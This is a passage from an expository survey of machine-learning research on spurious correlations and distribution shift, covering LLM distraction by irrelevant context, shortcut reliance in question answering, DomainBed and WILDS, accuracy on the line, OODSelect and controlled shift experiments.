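*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, which adds statements that seem relevant to the problem but require no operation. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of quantities so they could control exactly where the distractors went. They found that distractors affect both the choice of steps and the arithmetic, and that training on problems with strong distractors improves accuracy in and out of distribution.

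### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which usually helps. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that these models kept high accuracy on GSM-IC however long they reasoned. The researchers therefore built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

In the simplest task, the model is told that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, and is asked how many fruits it has. Up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or snippets of Python code, appear before the question. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but as its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the probability statements,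 and its accuracy with the code improved when it was told to reason for longer.

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when Gema and colleagues did not set its reasoning length. They sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. A model may write more because it has already made a mistake, so this comparison cannot show that length caused the errors. The results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence, because its accuracy also fell with longer reasoning when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

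Another task is to predict a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time has by far the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predict little. Claude Sonnet 3.7's predictions also got worse, Qwen3-32B's got better, and several models showed no clear trend. All the models made smaller errors when the prompt included other students with their grades, and Claude Opus 4 then kept relying on study time however long it reasoned.

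The nine models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so the exact accuracies may not carry over to newer ones.

### Learned cue or mere distraction

An irrelevant sentence could lower accuracy by acting as a learned cue. School problems rarely contain numbers that the solution does not need, so a model may have learned that a number in the text belongs in the calculation. The sentence could also be a distraction that lowers accuracy without any such association, like the brightened line that Nagarajan and colleagues drew on their training photographs.

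There is evidence for both. Shi and colleagues list using the irrelevant number as a common error, which is consistent with a learned cue. A variant of the counting task gives stronger evidence. Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions like famous puzzles. One example mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognized the puzzle and tried to solve it. When told how long to reason, they tended to do better with more irrelevant statements, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognize, whereas plain distraction would have made them do worse. The improvement was clearest for o3.

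*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that even random words before a question, which have no learned link to any particular answer, slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in all but one of the models tested. Related context sometimes helped.

Like adding random watermarks to ImageNet images, training on problems with distractors breaks a spurious link, in this case between a number appearing in a problem and being used in the solution. But it also makes irrelevant sentences familiar, so better accuracy after this training doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

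An experiment could test whether a model uses unneeded numbers because it has learned to use every number or because irrelevant text distracts it. Three copies of one model would be fine-tuned, the first on problems that need every number, the second on the same problems with extra sentences containing unneeded numbers, and the third on the same problems with extra sentences containing no numbers. All three would then be tested on problems with one unneeded number. If the model has learned to use every number, the third copy should do as badly as the first, because every number in its training data was still needed. If irrelevant text merely distracts the model, the third copy should do nearly as well as the second. The wrong answers would also help distinguish the two explanations, since a model that has learned to use every number should give the particular result that comes from using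 the extra one.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* uses a similar design. It compares models trained on data with a weak (10%) or strong (90%) spurious correlation, on tasks that include mathematics. Models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation.

### Choosing a test set for question answering

Researchers without a list of cues often test a model on a second dataset for the same task, hoping that reliance on cues will show up as lower accuracy. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether it does. They used models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. Five were popular public models, and the team trained the others.

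They measured reliance on five known cues, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each cue, they split SQuAD's validation set into questions the cue can solve and those it can't, and computed the relative drop in accuracy between the two. They then ranked the models by this drop and by accuracy on each test set. Kendall's τ, like the Spearman correlation, measures how well two rankings agree. Where the paper gives two slightly different values, the table shows both.

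| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by cues (τ) | Drop without cues after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 / 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 / 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Two of the five out-of-distribution sets were much worse guides than SQuAD's own validation set. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual format of these two sets' passages, such as markers between sections, affects the scores more than the cues do. The differences in τ among the top four sets are small given how few models were compared. Even a set with a fairly high τ may not rank the top models correctly. Choosing the best model by NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could give one that depends on the cues 23% more.

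The last column shows that a dataset can be good for testing models but bad for training them. TriviaQA was the best test set for ranking the models, but a model trained on it relied on the cues almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. The datasets share many cues, so an out-of-distribution test can fail to detect a model's reliance on them, and that reliance may even raise the model's score.

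## DomainBed and WILDS: benchmarks where the expected harm does not show

Out-of-distribution tests can also fail to detect a model's reliance on cues in tasks other than question answering. This may be true of DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of such tests. Their datasets combine data from several sources, called domains, such as different hospitals. Researchers train a model on some domains and test it on another. If models learn cues that hold only in the training domains, methods designed to suppress cues should beat ERM on these tests, but they mostly have not.

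*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets. WILDS followed in 2021 with ten datasets from real applications, including satellite images, tissue slides and text.

| Dataset | Suite | Task | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | DomainBed | Recognize seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars | Style: photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches |
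| Terra Incognita | DomainBed | Recognize animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras | Location of the camera |
| Camelyon17 | WILDS | Detect tumours in tissue slides | Hospital |
| CivilComments | WILDS | Flag toxic online comments | Demographic groups that the comments mention |

Before DomainBed, papers on the subject used different networks, datasets and rules for choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms, including IRM, under the same conditions with three rules for choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that earlier reported gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

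One possible reason is that these datasets mostly test diversity shift rather than correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes this distinction. In a correlation shift, a correlation differs between training and test data, as in Colored MNIST. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that training did not cover, as when a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons is tested on sketches. Because the network saw no sketches in training, it could not have learned a misleading link between sketches and a label.

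*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* offers a related explanation. The conditions that make spurious cues easier to remove on Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds can weaken in DomainBed, where the shifts are subtle and involve many dimensions.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by Miller, Taori and colleagues, compared many models on the same pairs of test sets and found that models with higher accuracy in distribution also had higher accuracy out of distribution. This held on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs), on satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, and on a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. Harmful cues should produce the opposite pattern, because the models that rely on them most should do better in distribution and worse out of distribution.

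The points lie close to a straight line if both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 61%. A set of models is on the line if, for some slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, every model $f$ satisfies

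$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right| \leq \epsilon .$$

Models on the line can lose a lot of accuracy under the shift. With $a = 2$ and no error, a model with 97.7% ID accuracy has 84.1% OOD accuracy, and a model with 84.1% ID accuracy has 69.1% OOD accuracy.

Many researchers read the pattern as evidence that harmful cues are rare in practice. On Colored MNIST, a rule that uses only colour beats one that uses only shape in training but does far worse at test time, so plotting test accuracy against training accuracy for these two rules gives a downward slope. Real benchmarks did not seem to produce such plots. Mania and Sra argued that this was because the shifts are mild, with the same kinds of example occurring with similar probability in both sets, and a weaker model seldom being right where a stronger one is wrong.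 A later large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no clear line on some datasets, but no trade-off between the two accuracies either.

However, a positive correlation shows only that most differences between models help or hurt them on both test sets. All the models could still rely on the same spurious cue. If the same background lowered every model's accuracy on the shifted test set by ten points, the whole line would move down, but the correlation would not change.

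### Inverse correlations and a narrow choice of models

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed trade-offs between ID and OOD accuracy because their models were too similar. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. For each network, they kept the features fixed and retrained the last layer with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. The ten networks had similar ID accuracy but quite different OOD accuracy. Within nearly every network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose over the epochs, but the range of ID accuracy was so narrow that the trend is easy to overlook.

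To cover a wider range, they trained 24 last layers at a time with a term in the loss that makes them differ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x} \sum_{i<j} \nabla_{h}\, g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_{h}\, g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the network's features for image $x$, and $g_i(h)$ is the highest class score from the $i$-th last layer. The product of two gradients is large when two layers respond to the same features, so the penalty pushes the layers towards different features. Among these classifiers, OOD accuracy often rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy rose further.

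Teney and colleagues also made the trade-off disappear by plotting only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one plot. The points then formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and widely scattered OOD accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same shape for this dataset.

Four of five further datasets showed inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy to some extent. On Waterbirds and on WildTime-arXiv, a text dataset whose distribution shifts over time, the epoch with the highest ID accuracy was not the one with the highest OOD accuracy. The common practice of using ID validation to decide when to stop training therefore loses some OOD accuracy on these datasets.

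Waterbirds has a misleading background by design, so it provides little evidence about natural data. Camelyon17 is better evidence, but its clearest trend came from a procedure meant to produce unusual classifiers. The experiments establish that a trade-off exists among possible models, but it is less clear how often it matters among the models people would ordinarily train and compare.

### When a shift exposes reliance on a cue

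Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turn the usual inference around. In their view, the line shows that a benchmark doesn't contain the harmful shifts it is supposed to test, and they call such a benchmark misspecified. (Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for almost the reverse, a case in which ERM's objective conflicts with OOD accuracy and the line slopes down.)

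The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper on the same argument, states one such condition in words: the non-causal correlation must reverse out of distribution, or its signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

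A simplified example shows why "weak enough" matters. Let the label be $y = \pm 1$. The core feature is normally distributed with mean $y$, and the cue with mean $my$, both with a standard deviation of 1 and independently of each other. A classifier adds the core feature to $w$ times the cue and answers with the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + wm}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}\right),$$

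so the fraction in brackets is the accuracy on the probit scale. In training, $m = 1$.

| Weight on the cue, $w$ | ID | OOD, cue half as strong ($m = 0.5$) | OOD, cue uninformative ($m = 0$) | OOD, cue reversed ($m = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

If the cue loses half its strength, both classifiers that use it lose accuracy but still beat the one that ignores it. On a benchmark with this shift, the method that removes the cue would rank last. The classifier with $w = 1$ does worse than the one that ignores the cue only when $m$ falls below about 0.41. The middle column also rises and then falls, much like the pattern Teney and colleagues found on Camelyon17.

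The training domains matter as well as the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results on Colored MNIST with three domains, each used in turn as the test domain. In two of them, colour usually agrees with the label, and in the third it usually disagrees. The methods tested did well on the first two and poorly on the third, so an average over all three would mix one failure with two successes. The gap remained after adding another domain in which colour agrees, but adding one in which it disagrees brought the worst domain much closer to the others, because training then included a reversed correlation.

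Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line (Stanford HAI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, 2025). They also examined CivilComments and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text.

They advise benchmark designers to look for natural interventions, events such as a pandemic that change the data without the researcher's help. A pandemic can abruptly alter which patients a hospital sees, so it might break a correlation that had held for years. They also advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, to avoid averaging results across datasets, and to consider other ways of selecting a model when the evaluation does not reflect the model's intended use.

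Their argument supports rejecting a benchmark with a clear line as a test of cue reliance, but a benchmark without a line is not necessarily a good test. Teney and colleagues list other reasons a line may be absent. If the shift is so severe that every model does poorly, OOD accuracy is low regardless of ID accuracy. If several features predict the label equally well in training, models with the same ID accuracy can differ widely in OOD accuracy. A benchmark's makers would still have to show that a particular cue changes and that models use it.

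Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" also depends on its purpose. A hospital can use a test set with accuracy on the line to learn how a model will do at one other hospital, provided the patients in the test set resemble those there.

### OODSelect: searching inside the test set

A benchmark can show a rising line overall and still contain many examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such examples with a method called OODSelect. It needs no annotations beyond the ordinary labels:

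1. Train many different models on the ID data. The researchers used between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, with more than 35 architectures and varied settings and pretraining.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID data and convert it to the probit scale.
3. Fill in a table $Z$ with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example. The entry $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise.
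4. Choose the number $S$ of OOD examples to select, and give each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Model $i$'s accuracy on the selection is the weighted average $\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j / \sum_j s_j$, again converted to the probit scale.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

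6. Use a second set of models to choose the best configuration, and report the correlation on a third set.

The first term in step 5 is the Pearson correlation across models, and the second keeps the size of the selection near $S$. Checking every subset would take far too long, and greedily adding one example at a time is not guaranteed to come close to the best subset. Weights between 0 and 1 make gradient descent possible, though it may stop at a local optimum.

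The strongest result comes from chest radiographs. The models learned from four collections to distinguish images with any abnormal finding from images with none, and were then tested OOD on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. Across the models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 when all of these images were used, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%).

That figure is not very stable. The paper's full results list a correlation of −0.46 (standard error 0.14) for the same number of images, −0.83 for 50,000 and −0.02 for 60,000. The correlation is clearly negative on the smaller subsets, at −0.91 or below for every size tested from 750 to 45,000.

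Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend using the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table gives the size of this subset for each dataset, and the correlation for two comparison sets of the same size, one chosen at random and one made up of the examples the models misclassified most often. Camelyon17 appears twice because two of its hospitals served as separate test sets. VLCS, another DomainBed dataset, combines four photo collections.

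| OOD data | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Share of all | Correlation, subset | Correlation, random | Correlation, most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
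| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

PACS has by far the smallest share, which fits the view that its change of style is a diversity shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that such a small selection may be mostly noise.

### Whether the search creates its own result

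A method that searches thousands of examples for a negative correlation may find one by chance. The main safeguard is to split the models into separate sets. For the radiographs, the selection of examples used about 1,080 models, the choice of configuration used another 360, and the reported correlation comes from the remaining 360. A selection that only fitted chance patterns in the first set would not produce a negative correlation in the third.

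Models in different sets can still make the same mistakes if they share an architecture. The researchers therefore repeated the radiograph test with each architecture family in only one set, so that ResNets, for instance, were used for either the selection or the final test, but not both. The correlation changed in strength but stayed negative.

The random subsets show that a smaller sample alone does not make the correlation negative. The most misclassified examples are a stricter control, because OODSelect might simply be selecting difficult or mislabelled ones. At the sizes in the table, this control gave a clearly positive correlation for the radiographs, CivilComments and both Camelyon17 hospitals. For VLCS and Terra Incognita it gave −0.23 and −0.22, with standard errors of 0.18, so at those sizes it does not distinguish OODSelect's selections from examples that are merely difficult.

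The control is weaker still in smaller samples. Its correlation is often exactly zero, probably because nearly every model gets the hardest examples wrong, which leaves no differences in accuracy to correlate. The correlation is also sometimes negative, reaching −0.51 for 500 images from hospital 5.

A few extreme models can largely determine a Pearson correlation, so the paper also reports Spearman correlations, which use only the models' ranks. These were negative for most subsets in the table, including CivilComments (−0.73), but positive for PACS (0.35) and hospital 5 (0.28). In those two cases the negative trend depends on outlying models, contrary to the paper's general conclusion.

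The size of a subset is also easy to misread. An image that every model gets right raises all the accuracies equally and hardly affects the correlation, so OODSelect can add such images freely. Suppose that a weak and a strong model both get 700 of 1,000 images right. On another 250, the weak model gets 150 right and the strong one 220. On the last 50, the weak model gets 40 right and the strong one 20. The strong model is more accurate overall, at 94% against 89%, but without the 250 images it is less accurate, at 96% against 98.7%. The remaining subset has 75% of the images, although the strong model does worse on only 50 of them, or 5% of the original 1,000. The 77% for radiographs therefore does not measure the share of patients whom better models harm.

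The controls also do not show what causes the inverse trend. Either a cue that misleads at the new hospital or a difference in labelling would produce it. The five radiograph collections had different annotation guidelines, so a model that learned the guidelines of the first four more exactly would appear to make more errors where the fifth collection's guidelines differ.

The images in the subsets give some support to the explanation by cues. In Terra Incognita, the selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones tended to be in the middle of the picture in daylight. The selected radiographs differed significantly from the full set in the proportions of each sex and race, and in the proportion showing support devices, such as tubes and drains. The proportion labeled "Pleural Other", a category for abnormalities of the lining around the lungs,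 rose from 61% to 68%. Drains are a known cue for collapsed lungs, but a different proportion of devices doesn't show that these models used drains as a cue.

Choosing the OOD images furthest from the training images in CLIP's feature space did not reproduce the result. Those images often gave positive correlations, so the selected examples are not just the most unusual ones. The researchers also tried to describe the subsets automatically, by having a language model propose differences and an image-text model score them. The descriptions included phrases such as "motion blur" for Terra Incognita, but they were inconsistent.

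In another test, vision-language models classified the images without training on these datasets. Their correlations on the OODSelect subsets were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The models may not have learned the same cues, since they did not train on the same ID data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution against taking this as robustness, because either both test sets were out of distribution for these models or both were in their training data.

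One could also argue that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps on average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that aggregate accuracy is too narrow a measure. For example, a link between gender and occupation can hold in both training and test data, so a model that uses it has higher overall accuracy but makes errors on people who don't fit the pattern. The disagreement is partly over the meaning of "spurious", but the choice of definition doesn't change those errors.

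### Predicting accuracy without labels

New data often has no labels, so researchers have tried to predict a model's OOD accuracy from its outputs on that data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Average thresholded confidence, for example, learns a confidence threshold from labelled ID data and predicts accuracy as the share of new inputs above it. Another method uses how often models agree, because ID and OOD agreement can follow a linear relationship, much as ID and OOD accuracy do.

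For each dataset, Yu and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between predicted and true performance across models. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, they tested only on the worst-performing group, such as blond men in CelebA.

Some of the methods also assume that each label is about as common in the new data as in the old. A worst group breaks this assumption because all its examples have the same label. On the worst group in Waterbirds, a perfect model would answer "waterbird" every time. One of these methods treats such uniform answers as a sign of failure, and its correlation there was −0.96. The last column of the table therefore averages only the five methods that do not need a mix of labels (four for CivilComments, because one of them does not work on text).

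| Test data | Shift | Mean correlation, all methods | Mean correlation, methods that need no label mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage, such as blur | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| PACS | Style | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| CivilComments | Demographic groups | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.19 | −0.26 |
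| Waterbirds | Worst group | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| CheXpert | Worst group | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The methods did well on artificial damage, which most earlier studies had used, but failed on the three datasets with strong cues, even after the correction for label mix. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason. A network that has linked blond hair with women can predict with high confidence that a blond man is not blond, so its confidence is high where its accuracy is low. Models that rely on the same cue would also agree on the wrong answer.

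As a control, Yu and colleagues tested the same five methods on one PACS category at a time. These test sets also have a single label but no strong spurious correlation. The mean correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so the single label is unlikely to have caused the failures. Another CelebA group, such as blond women, would have been a closer control, because PACS differs from CelebA in much more than its cues.

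There are also obstacles other than strong cues. None of the ten methods reached a correlation of 0.7 on Terra Incognita, even though the OODSelect study found that ID and OOD accuracy were closely related on that dataset. By contrast, NICO++, whose shift changes the background, was among the easiest datasets. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a shift that mostly changes which inputs occur and leaves the relation between input and label nearly intact.

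## Controlled comparisons: which other kinds of shift lower accuracy

Natural test sets such as NICO++ and Terra Incognita differ from their training data in many ways, so nobody can trace a drop in accuracy to a single cause. Controlled studies keep the make-up of the test set fixed and change one property of the training set.

### Rare and missing colours

Wiles and colleagues describe each image by a list of attributes. One attribute is the label, and another shifts between training and testing. Their simplest dataset, dSprites, contains ellipses, hearts and squares, which they coloured red, green or blue. The network has to name the shape. All nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common in the test set, but not in the training set.

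| Shift | Training images |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Each shape has its own colour, except in $N$ images with any combination |
| Low-data drift | Red and green are common, but only $N$ images are blue |
| Unseen data shift | No image is blue |

Under spurious correlation, $N$ has to be at least 1, because otherwise the training data fit "name the colour" as well as "name the shape". Unseen data shift is the paper's term for an unseen value.

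With $y$ for the label and $a$ for the shifting attribute, the mix of images factors as

$$p(y, a) = p(y \mid a)\, p(a).$$

Spurious correlation changes $p(y \mid a)$, while the other two shifts change $p(a)$. Blue hearts look the same in the training and test data, and only their frequency changes.

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. They summarize the results as gains over a plain ResNet rather than as losses caused by each shift, so the study is more useful for comparing methods than shifts.

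Learned augmentation gave the most consistent gains under spurious correlation. It uses a generative network to change the shifting attribute in training images, for example turning a red heart blue, which supplies the combinations that the training set lacks. Pretraining on ImageNet worked best when an attribute value was rare in the training set. When a value was missing, pretraining and simple augmentation (random crops and colour changes) did best overall.

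The ranking of methods varied by dataset, though. With unseen values, pretraining did best on the simpler datasets but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of coloured objects but harmful on Camelyon17's tissue images.

How much an unseen value lowered accuracy also depended on which attribute the networks had to predict, even when the images were the same. When they had to predict the colour of a shape that was missing from training, every method was nearly perfect.

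### Several shifts at once

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, combined the three shifts. For example, an object's colour might indicate its shape in training while one background colour is missing. They used five datasets with three shifting attributes each and made 33 training sets from each dataset: 9 with one shift, 18 with two and 6 with three. With three natural datasets added, they compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data. In the sets with a spurious correlation, 1% of the examples went against it.

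On average, accuracy fell as the number of shifts grew. But spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than low-data drift and unseen values together, and adding either one to spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy further. The comparison required training sets of equal size, so it relies mainly on dSprites and CelebA.

Part of this result probably follows from how the test sets are built. A network that names dSprites shapes purely by colour gets a third of the balanced test set right, which is chance. A network that has never seen blue can still get the other two colours right, and if it guesses on blue its accuracy is

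$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = 78\%.$$

If the model also has to guess whenever it sees a background colour that was missing from the training data, its accuracy is $\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{5}{9}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = 63\%$. Spurious correlation can lower accuracy more from the start, and once accuracy is near chance, another shift can hardly lower it further.

The correlation was also nearly perfect. Only about two of the roughly 227 images in a CelebA training set went against it, and a weaker correlation might not dominate in the same way. But spurious correlation lowered accuracy more than leaving out an attribute value did, even though the CelebA attributes have just two values each, so the network saw only one. Wiles and colleagues exclude this harder case from unseen data shift.

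Pretraining on ImageNet raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on the five controlled datasets from 62.4% to 81.5%. Without pretraining, four kinds of simple augmentation averaged 69.8%, compared with 63.3% for group DRO and 59.8% for IRM. With pretraining, the averages were 83.7%, 81.2% and 80.3%, respectively. Augmentation was less dependable on the three natural datasets, where it averaged 51.2% without pretraining, slightly less than the plain ResNet-18's 53.9%.

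Models not trained on the task, such as CLIP and GPT-4o, averaged 82.3% accuracy on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the natural ones. Much of that gap is probably due to unfamiliar material, since fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 raised its accuracy on iWildCam from 4.6% to 91.1%.

### Unfamiliar colours and misleading colours

Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguished a feature that carries no information about the label from one that is correlated with it. Their networks classified people in CelebA portraits as men or women, with hair colour as the irrelevant feature. They used 9,600 portraits, 1,200 for each combination of gender and hair colour (black, blond, brown or grey).

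In a *marginal* shift, the networks were trained on black and blond hair, each equally common in both genders, and tested on the two other colours. In a *conditional* shift, hair colour was correlated with gender in training, and the correlation was reversed at test time. A *joint* shift combined milder forms of both. Hu and colleagues ran the same comparison on handwritten digits in four colours. The table gives average accuracies over six networks for the portraits and five for the digits.

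| Shift | Portraits, ID | Portraits, OOD | Digits, ID | Digits, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal (new colours) | 97.9% | 87.8% | 93.9% | 37.9% |
| Conditional (reversed colours) | 99.1% | 28.3% | 97.6% | 0.3% |
| Joint | 97.0% | 67.7% | 96.7% | 20.9% |

An irrelevant feature can lower accuracy even if it had no relation to the label in training. Hu and colleagues show that a network trained only on black-haired faces becomes less confident of the right gender when the hair is grey. The effect was much larger on digits. A ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 red digits classified 98.9% of red digits correctly but only 9.1% of blue ones, no better than guessing. When trained on the full set of red digits, it classified 85.8% of blue digits correctly but only 59.7% of yellow ones.

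The colour was not correlated with any label, although Hu and colleagues call this a "marginal spurious correlation". The failure is closer to the one Nagarajan and colleagues caused with a brightened line.

The table overstates how much more misleading colours lower accuracy than new colours do, because the conditional test reverses the correlation completely. If half the test portraits had kept the training pairing, accuracy would have been about $(99.1 + 28.3)/2 = 63.7\%$, still far below the 87.8% for new colours.

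Which kind of shift lowers accuracy more may also depend on how strong the shift is. As Hu and colleagues made the marginal shift stronger in steps, accuracy fell almost steadily. Under the conditional shift, accuracy barely changed at first, then dropped sharply when the shift was close to its strongest. A mild correlation could therefore lower accuracy less than a few missing colours.

### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

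Outside such experiments, nobody sets the strength of a shift by hand. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, estimate it from the data, with separate measures for diversity shift and correlation shift. Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, with density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ at test time. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ those that occur in both. Then

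$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\, dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\, \sum_y \big|p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)\big|\, dz.$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either set.

Suppose red and green are equally common, and each appears with one of the two labels in 10% of its training images and 90% of its test images. The sum over the two labels is $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$ for each colour, so $D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}(\frac{1}{2}\times 1.6 + \frac{1}{2}\times 1.6) = 0.8$ and $D_{\text{div}} = 0$. On what appears to be the same version of Colored MNIST, Ye and colleagues estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0. When they coloured the test digits blue, which was almost absent from training, they estimated a correlation shift of 0 and a diversity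 shift of 0.93.

These estimates use a network trained to distinguish training examples from test examples, given each image and its label. The network has to extract whatever differs between the two sets, and its features stand in for $z$.

Most of the OOD datasets measured had mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominated in PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17. Correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST, NICO (images of animals and vehicles in different contexts) and a modified version of CelebA. ImageNetV2 also had a measurable correlation shift, even though it looks almost the same as ImageNet.

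OoD-Bench then compared 16 algorithms on these seven datasets. None was consistently better than ERM under both kinds of shift. The three that scored above ERM under diversity shift scored below it under correlation shift, and group DRO and V-REx, a method related to IRM, did the reverse.

The pattern is weaker than it appears because the score counts any difference larger than ERM's standard error on a dataset. Group DRO's advantage under correlation shift came entirely from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy was 32.5% and ERM's was 29.9%. Both are well below the 50% expected from guessing. IRM reached 60.2% on Colored MNIST but did worse than ERM on CelebA (85.4% against 87.2%).

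### When the same inputs get different labels

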